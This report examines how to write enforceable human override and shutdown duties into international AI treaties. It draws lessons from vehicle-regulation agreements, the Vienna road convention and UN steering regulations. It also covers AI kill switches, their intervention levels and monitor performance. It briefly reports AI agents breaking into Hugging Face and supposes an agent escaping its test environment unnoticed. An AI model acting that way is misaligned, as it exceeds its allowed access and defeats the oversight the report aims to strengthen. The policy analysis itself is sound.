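# Writing enforceable human override and shutdown requirements into international AI agreements

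## What it means to override or stop a system, and how vehicle rules cross borders

Human override and shutdown requirements are legal rules requiring that a person be able to take over from an automated system, switch it off, or end its operation altogether. Vehicle regulations have contained such rules for years. Legislators have begun to propose them for artificial intelligence (AI), but no binding global treaty yet requires states to ensure that people can shut an AI system down.

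A parliament can write "humans must be able to stop the system" into domestic law and leave a regulator to work out the details, but governments that put the same words into a treaty have no shared regulator. If engineers in California build a system and a laboratory in Germany tests it, an official in Japan can check the claim that humans can stop it only if the treaty specifies what counts as stopping, how fast it must happen, what condition the system must end up in, which test proves it, and whose certificate Japan must accept.

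### Override, deactivation and shutdown

People use "stop" for several acts that an inspector would have to test in different ways.

An *override* is a human input that takes precedence over what the system is doing, though the system may stay on. A driver overrides cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The car speeds up, and when the driver releases the pedal, cruise control returns the car to the set speed.

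*Deactivation* means switching a function off so that it stops acting until someone switches it on again. Turning off autocorrect in a phone's settings is deactivation. (Retyping a single word that autocorrect got wrong is only an override.)

*Shutdown* means ending an AI system's operation, either entirely or at a named place, so that it can take no further action. For example, when a shop shuts down its customer-service chatbot, the bot stops answering customers and issuing refunds.

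Shutting down a car's driving system at motorway speed puts its passengers in danger. Rules on stopping therefore also need the term *safe state*, meaning the condition a system must reach after it stops, such as a car at a standstill with its hazard lights on.

### How machines stop

Factory engineers have long had a vocabulary for this. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power that feeds the actuators, the motors and other parts that make a machine move. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives them in a line each:

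- Category 0: the power goes off at once, and the machine stops in an uncontrolled way.
- Category 1: the power stays on until the machine has come to rest, and then goes off.
- Category 2: the machine comes to rest under control, and the power stays on.

A heavy machine part keeps moving after the power is cut, so cutting the power immediately may not be the safest way to stop a machine. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns operators to keep everybody out of the machine's zone until it has coasted to rest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop the arm follows the path to a standstill and only then loses power. ABB's IRC5 robot controller gives the servo motors about one second to bring the arm to rest before it cuts the power, according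 to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of its manual.

A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop, which a person must trigger by hand. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* specifies that one person's action must be enough. A European Commission document adds that the device must halt the hazardous functions as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks". Category 2 is unsuitable because the power stays on, and wenglor's *Stop Category* reserves it for changes of operating mode. Schneider Electric notes that the choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the machine's risk assessment. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue entry for the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 (since withdrawn), lists a red actuator on a yellow background and provisions for testing the device and preventing accidental activation.

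In *Robot stopping functions*, ABB's robot safety manual classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards. An AI treaty that relied on a stop button alone would therefore hold AI developers to a lower standard than industry already applies to owners of robot arms.

The stop categories apply imperfectly to software. An AI agent that loses its computing power halfway through moving a company's files has in effect undergone a category 0 stop, and the half-finished job may do more harm than another minute of operation. But a controlled stop lets a misbehaving system keep running for that minute. Drafters who write "immediately" into a shutdown clause should decide which kind of stop they want.

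### Why "off" is less clear for an AI model

A factory machine usually stands in one place and has a power supply that someone can isolate. A trained AI model consists of numbers, its *model weights*, and whoever has a copy can run it. Running the model to produce outputs or actions (*inference*) can happen in many data centres at once. Companies can turn off individual servers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported, but powerful systems run across many machines, and no single switch stops them all. Shutting down one site leaves the others running, and even shutting down every site the developer controls does not stop a copy on somebody else's computers.

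In November 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji. It describes a series of levels at which someone can intervene, from the hardware and buildings an AI system needs to the software and communications links through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or firms with technical control of the switch there. An intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. A treaty that puts the shutdown duty on "the developer" can therefore miss the party able to carry it out, such as a cloud company or a network operator in another country.

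At each level the action can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address for a while or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions disrupt more people unconnected to the incident. The appropriate action depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest responding to a criminal who misuses a commercial model by blocking the person's internet address or restricting access to the model. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing may call for several broad measures at once and much more coordination.

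They argue that before anyone issues a shutdown order, someone has to find out where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Verification is the hardest part for a treaty. A foreign inspector can see that a robot arm has stopped, but a powered-down server rack in one country is poor evidence that no copy of the system is running in another.

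Some products already offer stops that range from narrow to broad. Axios described a tool from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. An outsider could at least test whether staff meet that time limit.

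A shutdown switch is of little use if nobody knows when to press it. Anthropic ran its automated monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ten times against 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every run and caught only eight every time. Override and shutdown clauses tend to cover the mechanism for stopping a system, but results like these suggest that the monitoring needs its own test.

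Controls on chips would do the most to reach copies of a system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the measures authorities could impose on data centres, along with limits on the links between chips and checks on what kind of work the chips are doing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. It conceded that countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism.

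The Center for Data Innovation quickly objected in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) that chip-level kill switches would raise costs for American chipmakers and make foreign users fear that the US government could shut down their computers unilaterally. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if another government tried the same. This argument is stronger against a switch controlled by one country than against an internationally agreed one. Still, a treaty has to specify who may use a chip-level switch and on what grounds, or few governments will allow the chips to be imported.

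### The 1958 Agreement: one approval, many markets

Carmakers had to deal with foreign certificates long before AI companies did. The 1968 road traffic convention covers what a driver must be able to do. Two other agreements, both made in Geneva under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, cover how governments set technical rules for vehicles. Under one of them, governments also recognise each other's approvals.

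The older treaty dates from 1958, and its current text is the third revision (United Nations, 2016). Its contracting parties (the states and regional bodies bound by it) draw up UN Regulations for particular vehicles, systems and parts. Each Regulation must contain technical requirements, test methods for demonstrating compliance, and conditions for approval. Where appropriate, the requirements must describe performance and leave the design to the manufacturer.

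The central procedure is *type approval*, in which a government authority certifies, before a product is sold, that its design meets a Regulation. The manufacturer applies in only one country, and separately for each type of vehicle or part. That country's approval authority, in Britain the Vehicle Certification Agency, appoints a *technical service*, a laboratory or inspection body that runs the tests or supervises them at the manufacturer's site. The authority must choose for testing the variant that will represent the type under the worst conditions, and must record its reasons. If the type passes, it receives an approval number that identifies the country, the Regulation and its version.

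Other countries then have to trust a laboratory they did not choose, so the Agreement regulates the laboratories too. A technical service must have proven experience in its field and be free from the influence of interested parties, and the competent authority must review its assessment at least every three years. A manufacturer may act as its own technical service only where a Regulation expressly allows it. In March 2026 the parties voted to tighten the standards for bodies that audit management systems. The reason, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to require technical services performing audits and certification of management systems*, is that UN Regulations increasingly rely on audits of a manufacturer's processes as well as tests of the product. AI rules would probably rely on such audits even more.

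In return, the agreement provides *mutual recognition*. Under Article 3, every party that applies a Regulation must accept approvals granted under it "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Governments do not always comply. European tyre makers complained to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body that oversees these rules, that several parties had demanded extra documents for tyres that other parties had already approved. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, other industry groups shared the concern but had not had the problem themselves, and the forum referred the parties to Article 3.

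An approval covers a design, but buyers get copies of it, so the Agreement also sets rules on *conformity of production*. Before granting an approval, the authority must check that the maker can keep its output identical to the approved type. It then reviews the maker's controls at least once every three years, and inspectors may pick samples at random for physical tests. A maker that changes the type must tell the authority without delay, and the authority decides whether the change needs new tests. These rules suit brakes better than they suit AI models, which companies update far more often and which can behave differently after a change that looks minor on paper.

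Recognition is conditional. A country that finds a non-conforming product notifies the authority that approved it, and that authority must ensure the problem is fixed. If the product breaches the technical requirements, other countries may ban its sale and use in the meantime. If the problem isn't fixed within three months, the issuing country must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. It can extend the deadline by up to three more months, unless another party that applies the Regulation objects. Disagreements over what a Regulation means go first to the other approval authorities, which have fourteen days to comment, and then, if necessary, to WP.29's working parties. Three months would be far too long for an AI shutdown rule, though the power to ban a product in the meantime partly offsets the delay.

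The parties can also change the rules without negotiating a new treaty. A committee of all the parties adopts a new Regulation by a four-fifths majority of those present and voting. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, the Regulation takes effect for every party that has not opted out. Amendments follow the same procedure among the parties that apply the Regulation, and once adopted they bind all of them, including those that voted against. A party that does not accept the result may stop applying the Regulation on one year's notice. Major changes come in numbered *series of amendments*, with dates after which other countries may refuse approvals under the older version. Changes can come quickly. For Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, the United Nations lists eleven notices of amendment between October 2021 and January 2026.

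If a new technology does not fit an existing Regulation, a country may provisionally approve it for its own territory and ask the committee to authorise an exemption, which again requires a four-fifths majority. The country must show through tests that the product is at least as safe as the Regulation requires.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations* lists 62 current parties, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and Russia, but not the United States, Canada, China or India. A state may join and decline any or all of the Regulations, so membership alone is a poor guide to its duties. Cambodia joined in February 2026 and declared itself bound by none of them (United Nations, 2026). Mongolia joined in April without such a declaration, and every Regulation took effect there in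 June (United Nations, 2026).

### The 1998 Agreement: shared rules, national certificates

The Agreement also acknowledges *self-certification*, under which the maker declares that its product complies and the government checks afterwards, for example by sampling products on the market. The United States uses self-certification, so a system based on government approval before sale suits it poorly. The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) offered such countries an alternative. Its parties agree on global technical regulations, which, like UN Regulations, must include a test method. Each country then turns them into national law in its own way and may enforce them through type approval or self-certification.

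The trade-off is a much weaker obligation. The parties establish each global regulation by consensus, so a single party can block one by objecting, provided it explains its objection in writing within 60 days. A party that votes in favour must put the regulation into its domestic rule-making process and try to decide quickly, but it may still decline to adopt the regulation if it gives its reasons. A party that has adopted a regulation may later amend or rescind it after giving notice. No party has to accept another's approvals, so a manufacturer that passes the agreed test in one country may have to prove compliance again in the next.

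The United Nations lists 40 parties to this looser agreement, including the United States, China, India and Canada as well as the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, have accepted shared test methods for vehicles under it but have stayed out of the agreement that would require them to honour foreign certificates. That is some evidence of what they might sign for AI, though vehicle trade and AI security are different enough that it should not carry too much weight.

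Parties need reminders to meet even the Agreement's looser duties. A party that voted for a regulation but has neither adopted nor rejected it after a year must file a status report, and another every year until it decides. The other parties learn from these reports what happened to a rule they agreed on together. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows the Agreement's executive committee repeating its request that parties submit their status reports.

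## The 1968 road traffic convention and the words "overridden or switched off"

The Convention on Road Traffic, signed in Vienna in November 1968, covers how people use vehicles on the road. It has 91 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* status page. Since March 2016 it has contained a short provision on systems that a driver can override or switch off.

### A driver in control at all times

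Article 8(1) requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 8(5) requires every driver to be able "at all times" to control the vehicle or guide the animals. Article 13(1) requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

These duties raised few questions while cars did little without the driver. A driver assistance system may brake or correct the steering because the driver has failed to do so, and for that moment the driver is arguably not in control. The 1968 wording supports that reading, but it also supports the view that a driver who can take over at any time remains in control, as with cruise control.

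By 2013 the carmakers' international association, OICA, had proposed language to set limits on automated systems, noting that the words "at all times" had raised doubts about modern driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) summarises the proposal. The UN working party responsible for the convention, WP.1, had trouble agreeing on a response. The options debated ranged from making no change to referring to the technical vehicle regulations, according to UN slides by Schneuwly. In January 2014 Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy submitted an amendment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014). WP.1 adopted it that March, and it came into force on 23 March 2016.

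### Two ways to comply

The amendment added a paragraph, Article 8(5bis), and left the older duties exactly as they were. It uses a technique called *deeming*: if a stated condition holds, the law treats a duty as met, whether or not a court would have reached that result from the original words. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), an issue of the Dutch official treaty series, gives the full text. It applies to "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven" and offers two routes to compliance with Articles 8(5) and 13(1):

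- The regulations route: the system meets the conditions on construction, fitting and use in international legal instruments on vehicles. A footnote identifies these as the UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement and the global technical regulations under the 1998 Agreement.
- The override route: the system does not meet those conditions, but the driver can override it or switch it off.

A lane-keeping assistant that meets the UN Regulation on steering counts as complying with the convention's duty of control, even though the car sometimes steers itself. A similar assistant that doesn't follow any UN rule also complies if the driver can override it or switch it off.

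Article 39 requires vehicles that cross borders to satisfy the convention's technical annex. Under a matching change to that article, systems and parts that conform to the same international instruments now count as satisfying the annex.

The regulations route in Article 8(5bis) depends on conformity and does not mention a certificate. Type approval is the obvious proof of conformity with a UN Regulation, but for a global technical regulation the only evidence may be the manufacturer's own declaration. The article does not name anyone to decide whether a system conforms.

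Both routes are also safe harbours, meaning that satisfying either is enough for compliance but neither is compulsory. A system that fails both is not automatically illegal, but its maker would have to argue from the original words that the driver remains in control, as everyone had to before 2016. Drafters who want to oblige AI developers to provide a shutdown should therefore be careful about copying this form, because a clause that deems systems compliant if people can stop them does not by itself forbid systems that people cannot stop.

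### What the words leave open

The override condition applies only to systems outside the UN technical rules. For systems covered by those rules, the convention no longer requires that the driver be able to intervene, so any such requirement has to come from the relevant Regulation.

At least 29 of the convention's 91 parties are outside the 1958 Agreement and have no vote on UN Regulations. Article 8(5bis) does not refer to the Regulations as they stood on a particular date, so the natural reading is that whenever the vehicle regulators tighten or loosen a Regulation, they also change what the convention permits. This keeps an old treaty usable as technology changes, but a government worried about losing human control has to follow the technical committees as well as the treaty.

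Because of the word "or", a system qualifies if the driver can override it but not switch it off, even if it resumes its own course a second later. A system also qualifies if the driver can switch it off but cannot override it while it is on. The text does not specify when the switch must work, so a manufacturer could argue that a menu setting available only in a parked car is enough. Such a setting would be little help to a driver whose car started braking for no reason on a motorway. In the terms used earlier, the convention accepts either override or deactivation and does not require shutdown.

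The wording also differs between languages. The English text uses "overridden or switched off", while the equally official French text uses *neutralisés ou désactivés* ("neutralised or deactivated"). Neutralising a system suggests making it ineffective, which is arguably more than pushing against it for a moment. The Dutch translation uses a verb meaning "taken over", which changes the meaning again. An AI treaty would probably have at least six official languages, so defining "override" in the text would be safer than relying on translators to choose equivalent words.

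The clause does not specify how hard a driver may have to push to override the system, how quickly the system must yield, or how to test that it does. It also defines no safe state, so it does not govern what the car does after the driver switches the system off. Engineers have to look for such details in the technical regulations, including the one on steering. But a system that relies on the override route is by definition outside those regulations, so the convention provides no override test for the systems that most need one.

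Governments that disagree about the meaning have limited ways to settle it. Article 52 allows one party to take another to the International Court of Justice, but about twenty parties have opted out of all or part of that article, including Russia, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and Viet Nam. But Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland withdrew their opt-outs between 1989 and 1997. Norway rejected a substantive rule, declining to be bound by Article 8(5) at all, though it made no such reservation to Article 13(1).

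### Article 34bis: a vehicle with nobody driving

Article 8(5bis) deals with the duties to control the vehicle but does not change the duty in Article 8(1) to have a driver, so a car with nobody at the wheel was still a problem after 2016. According to the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), eight governments, including France, Finland, Russia and Sweden, proposed a further amendment to increase legal certainty. WP.1, by then called the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, adopted it in September 2020, with Germany abstaining.

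Article 34bis, in force since 14 July 2022, also deems a requirement satisfied, in this case the requirement for a driver. It applies while a vehicle is using an *automated driving system* that complies with domestic technical regulations and any applicable international instrument on the vehicle's design, and with domestic legislation on how such vehicles may operate.

The convention defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercise "dynamic control of a vehicle on a sustained basis". Dynamic control means all the real-time work of moving the vehicle: steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. A system that steers while a human watches the road does not meet this definition and stays under Article 8(5bis).

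The sponsors' explanatory memorandum, printed with the adopted text in UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2020), confirms that the new deeming provision does not apply to Article 8(5bis) systems. The provision applies only while the vehicle is using the automated system. The memorandum describes the design rules as the basis for type approval or self-certification, so countries that use either approach can rely on the article. A country may also add its own requirements for operation.

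Article 34bis contains no override condition. If a country's rules allow a car in which nobody can take over or switch anything off, the convention treats its driver requirement as met. A country can still require a stop button or a remote operator, but the requirement has to come from its own law or from an international instrument that it applies. One such instrument could be the set of UN rules for driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026, which a UN official expected to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

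The text also leaves unclear what happens to the driver's duties in Articles 8(5) and 13(1). It deems the requirement to *have* a driver satisfied but does not mention those duties. They may lapse when there is no human driver, or domestic law may have to assign them to somebody. The memorandum states only that the approach respects the convention's substantive requirements, which does not settle the point.

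The last sentence of Article 34bis limits its effect to the territory of the country whose rules apply. According to the memorandum, no party has to accept automated driving systems on its roads "merely because another party allows them", and no party has to act to prevent their use. A driverless shuttle that is lawful in France may have to stop at the Italian border unless Italian law also allows it. This is close to the opposite of mutual recognition under the 1958 Agreement. It probably made the amendment easier to accept, because a government that disliked driverless cars gave up nothing by letting other countries have them.

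Territorial limits suit cars because a car is in one country at a time. An AI system can run in a data centre in one country, take instructions from a user in a second and act on computers in a third. Drafters who borrow this sentence for an AI treaty would have to decide which of those countries the limit refers to.

### Who counts as the driver

Articles 8(1) and 8(5) do not specify where the driver has to be. A person who steers a car from an office, using cameras and a mobile connection, might be its driver, and the car might then comply without relying on Article 34bis. But the driver must be able to control the car at all times, and a mobile connection can drop. Someone who only advises an automated system, for example by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry, looks less like a driver.

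Governments were still working on this when they adopted Article 34bis. UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020) shows the United Kingdom revising a paper on drivers who operate a vehicle from outside it, after the group had spent its previous session on the "complex issues" this raised. At the same session, human-factors specialists presented guidance on the difficulties of supporting and controlling automated vehicles remotely. A separate paper on what people may do in an automated vehicle besides driving went back to its authors because delegates could not agree on which vehicles it covered.

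Who counts as the driver also matters for the override route, which requires that *the driver* be able to override the system or switch it off. If a technician at the manufacturer's headquarters can stop the car but the person in the front seat cannot, compliance depends on which of them is the driver. An AI agreement that requires only that "a human must be able to stop it" also leaves open which human must have that ability.

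Some governments wanted a new treaty on automated vehicles instead of further additions to the old one. The UN's Inland Transport Committee at first declined to approve a group of experts to draft it, and asked WP.1 to reconsider the group's terms of reference. Canada and the United States said at the September 2020 session that no new convention was needed. The group went ahead, and an agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the 1968 Vienna Convention and the UN Regulations* (2022) lists it among the bodies expected to report to the vehicle regulators that November.

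### How silence becomes consent

Both amendments became law through *tacit acceptance*, a procedure in which a state that does not respond counts as agreeing. The United Nations' *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) sets out the rules, which are in Article 49 of the convention:

1. A party proposes an amendment with an explanatory memorandum, and the UN Secretary-General circulates it.
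2. Parties have twelve months to accept it, reject it or ask for a conference.
3. If fewer than one-third reject it or ask for a conference, the amendment passes.
4. Six months later it binds every party except those that rejected it or asked for a conference. They may accept it later.

The convention has 91 parties, so 31 objections block an amendment at this stage. The Secretary-General must still convene a conference on the proposal if fewer than half of the parties reject it and at least one-third (and no fewer than ten) accept it or want a conference. The conference can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority.

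Few governments reply to proposed amendments. The UN's status page records express acceptances of Article 8(5bis) from only Finland and Switzerland, yet the amendment took effect for every party. For Article 34bis, it lists express acceptances from Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The British government laid the text before Parliament in October 2021 and accepted it in January 2022, a few days before the deadline. No party rejected a later set of amendments, according to the United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024).

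Parties do object to amendments when they care enough. In 1993 Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected a rule on giving way when joining a motorway, while the other amendments in the package went ahead. Norway preferred drivers to merge in turn.

This procedure is attractive for an AI treaty because inattentive governments cannot hold up an update. But a government's silence is weak evidence that it has the laws or inspectors to carry out a new duty. The procedure also takes at least eighteen months from circulation, so figures that may need frequent revision, such as a time limit for shutdown, would be better placed in a technical annex with a faster amendment procedure.

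### The amendment that failed

The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic also requires every vehicle to have a driver. Its 103 parties include the United States, Canada, Japan, India and Australia, none of which has joined the 1968 convention. Austria, Belgium, France and Italy tried to amend the 1949 convention in parallel, and the Secretary-General circulated their proposal in November 2015.

Under the 1949 convention, silence does not count as accepting an amendment. Article 31, quoted in the United Nations' *Proposition d'amendement aux articles 8 et 22* (2015), gives parties four months to reply. An amendment passes without a conference only if two-thirds of them expressly accept it, which today means letters from 69 governments. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* page for the 1949 treaty lists the 2015 proposal and a further notice of March 2016, but no acceptance. Austrian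 and French proposals from the 1960s also failed. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* notes that no amendment to the 1949 convention has succeeded, and that concern about this procedure helped bring about the 1968 conference.

The 1949 text is stronger in one respect, because a conference that adopts an amendment can decide, by a two-thirds majority, that it is too important for parties to opt out of. A state that refuses the amendment, and still has not accepted it a year after it takes effect, ceases to be a party. The 1968 amendment procedure has no such rule. A rule like this could be useful in an AI agreement, where one country's refusal to require a shutdown capability might endanger the rest, though it would also remove the countries that the others most want to keep in.

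How much the failure matters depends on how one reads the original duties. In a memorandum on Article 34bis, the UK government (2021) argued that both conventions were already flexible enough for the safe use of automated vehicles and that the amendment merely clarified the position. It added that the parties to the 1949 convention had not pressed for a similar change. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in American cities under the unamended 1949 text, so either the flexible reading is correct or no other government has thought it worth bringing a case.

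## Steering assistance: how much force an override may take

The 1968 convention leaves technical regulations to set how much force a driver may need to override a system. For steering, this is done in UN Regulation No. 79, which began with a general statement that drivers can override the assistance and later added a force limit in newtons and a track test. The test shows whether the steering yields when a person turns the wheel, but not whether an ordinary driver will be paying enough attention to turn it. The newer UN Regulation No. 171 mainly addresses driver attention.

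### From "deliberate action" to 50 newtons

Cars traditionally had a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, and regulators assumed a sturdy link would not fail. UNECE's *Regulation No 79* (2008), which gives the text as it stood in 2006, allowed steering without such a link and covered systems that help the driver steer. According to its introduction, a driver can always override the assistance "by deliberate action", such as swerving around something unexpected.

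Those words rule out an accidental nudge, but they don't specify anything a test laboratory can measure. A light turn of the wheel and a two-handed wrench that a frail driver could not manage are both deliberate actions. Laboratories in two countries could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same car, and under mutual recognition both countries would have to accept the more lenient one.

The 02 series of amendments, in force since 10 October 2017, kept the phrase and added figures. Australia reprinted the amended Regulation in its own rules, the Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 90/00)* (2018). The amendments sort steering assistance by how much the system does without the driver:

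- Corrective steering: short interventions, for instance when the car drifts out of its lane or a side wind hits it.
- Category A: parking and other manoeuvres at up to 10 km/h.
- Category B1: help with staying in the lane.
- Category B2: keeping the car in its lane for extended periods without further commands.
- Categories C and D: a single manoeuvre, such as a lane change, that the driver commands (C) or confirms (D).
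- Category E: choosing and completing manoeuvres for extended periods without asking the driver.

Overriding the steering assistance may take no more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. This limit covers corrective steering (paragraph 5.1.6.1.3) and Category B1 (paragraph 5.6.2.1.3). Categories B2 to E had no limit because the Regulation excluded them until its drafters could agree on specific provisions. The Regulation allows a tight, slow turn in a passenger car to take up to 150 newtons when the steering is intact and 300 when part of it has failed.

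The Regulation also requires that the driver be able to turn off a Category B1 system at any time with a single action. The system must then stay off until the driver deliberately turns it on again. A lane-keeping system therefore needs both override and deactivation, whereas the convention accepts either.

Category A has no force limit, but the driver must be able to deactivate the system at any time. A driver who parks the car by remote control from outside must keep operating the control throughout the manoeuvre. If the driver lets go, walks out of range (six metres at most) or loses the signal, the car must stop immediately. Drafters of an AI agreement could adapt this rule for short, risky tasks by requiring an agent to halt when its supervisor's confirmations stop arriving, though this would be harder to apply to an agent that works through the night.

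### The override test, step by step

Annex 8 of the Regulation sets out the test for Category B1:

1. The laboratory uses a flat, dry asphalt or concrete track at between 0 and 45 °C, with a marked lane at least 3.5 metres wide.
2. The test driver takes a curve at constant speed, within the system's speed range, and applies no force to the wheel, so that the system does the steering.
3. The curve must demand a sideways acceleration of 80 to 90 per cent of the minimum value that the Regulation lists for that speed.
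4. The driver then pushes the wheel to override the system and leave the lane.
5. The laboratory records the force the driver applies during the manoeuvre.
6. The system passes if the force stays below 50 newtons.

For a passenger car at 110 km/h, the listed minimum is 0.8 m/s², so the curve must require a sideways acceleration between 0.64 and 0.72 m/s². Sideways acceleration equals speed squared divided by the curve's radius, so the curve must be a gentle motorway bend with a radius of roughly 1,300 to 1,460 metres.

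The test for corrective steering is similar. The driver lets the car head out of its lane until the system intervenes, then steers against the correction while the laboratory records the force.

Any competent laboratory can repeat this test and compare its figure with another's, which was impossible with "deliberate action" alone. But the conditions are mild, because the override test uses the minimum sideways acceleration from the table. The lane-keeping test uses a curve that demands 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum the manufacturer has declared, which can be as high as 3 m/s². A system that steers hard in tight bends, and might resist the driver hard there too, may therefore be physically tested for override only in an easy bend. The laboratory must also repeat the lane-keeping test across the speed ranges, but it is not told to do so for the override test. For everything else, the manufacturer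 may show compliance with documents.

The 1958 Agreement requires the authority to test the worst-case variant of a vehicle, but Annex 8 does not require a test at the worst moment for an override. It also sets no time limit for the system to yield. A shutdown test for AI could easily repeat both omissions, for example by stopping an idle system on one server and relying on the developer's paperwork for a busy system running on thousands.

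### Drivers who are not paying attention

A test driver is awake, knows what is about to happen and intends to override the system. An ordinary driver may not be paying attention, so the 02 series added timed warnings. While a B1 system is active, the car must be able to detect whether the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver lets go, the car must show a picture of hands on a wheel within 15 seconds. Within 30 seconds of the driver letting go, the picture must turn red and a sound must start. If the driver still does not respond, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds and sound a different alarm for at least five seconds.

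A driver can therefore ignore the wheel for a minute, in which a car at 130 km/h covers more than two kilometres. The steering assistance then switches off, but the rule for B1 systems does not require the car to reach a safe state by slowing down or stopping.

The Regulation lets manufacturers choose how to detect hands, as long as they explain the method to the laboratory. A sensor that detects a slight pull on the wheel may mistake a weight for a hand. In 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered the makers of the "Autopilot Buddy" to stop selling it. The gadget clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel and silenced its hands-off warnings. Drivers can also defeat the check by resting a hand on the wheel while they read their phones.

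In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because, in NHTSA's view, Autopilot's checks on driver engagement might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added more alerts and controls. In April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. This was a poor design because the safeguard was meant to prevent misuse by those same drivers.

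Doubts about driver monitoring continued in September 2026, when a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's system works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos of 43 sleeping drivers show why a force limit is not enough, since a car whose driver has fallen asleep could still pass the 50-newton test. They don't show how common the problem is among all Tesla drivers.

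### Regulation 171 makes monitoring a condition of use

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) entered into force on 22 September 2024 and covers *driver control assistance systems*, which continuously help with both steering and speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Its rules on stopping are more detailed than those for lane keeping in the 02 series of Regulation 79.

The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time. Once it is off, the car may not automatically switch to another system that continuously steers or controls its speed, so a manufacturer cannot offer an off button that only activates a similar function. The system must also be off each time the driver starts the car.

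The effect of an override depends on which control the driver uses. The speed assistance must yield when the driver brakes or accelerates harder than the system. It then resumes after acceleration, but after braking it may not resume until the driver takes a separate action. Overriding the steering assistance takes no more than 50 newtons of steering force. The system may stay active during an override, provided the driver's input has priority. An AI clause could similarly distinguish an instruction to stop, which would have a lasting effect, from a minor correction, which would not.

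The larger change concerns the driver. A system may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor whether the driver is disengaged. The car must track both the hands and the eyes, using gaze or head position for the eyes. The table compares the latest permitted times, in seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

| | Regulation 79 (B1): hands off | Regulation 171: hands off | Regulation 171: eyes off the road |
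|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 | 5 (10 if the eyes are on the road) | 5 |
| Stronger warning | 30 | 15 (20) | 8 |
| Alert to take direct control | none | no separate deadline | 13 |
| Final response | 60: assistance switches off | 25 (30): car begins a safe stop | 18: car begins a safe stop |

The figures for Regulation 171 apply above 10 km/h. They are sums of the maximum delays at each stage, so a manufacturer may intervene sooner. If a driver triggers more than one of these stops, the system must also be unavailable to them until the next start.

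The introduction acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", so it may miss a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. It also warns that a better system makes drivers more likely to trust it and less likely to supervise it. The same probably holds for a person who approves an AI agent's actions all day. If the first thousand were fine, the person will give the next one little scrutiny, and there is no equivalent of eye tracking to check whether they are exercising judgement.

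Even so, the Regulation accepts that a system may not follow every country's traffic rules during manoeuvres, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for what the system cannot do. This is reasonable only if the driver actually stays involved.

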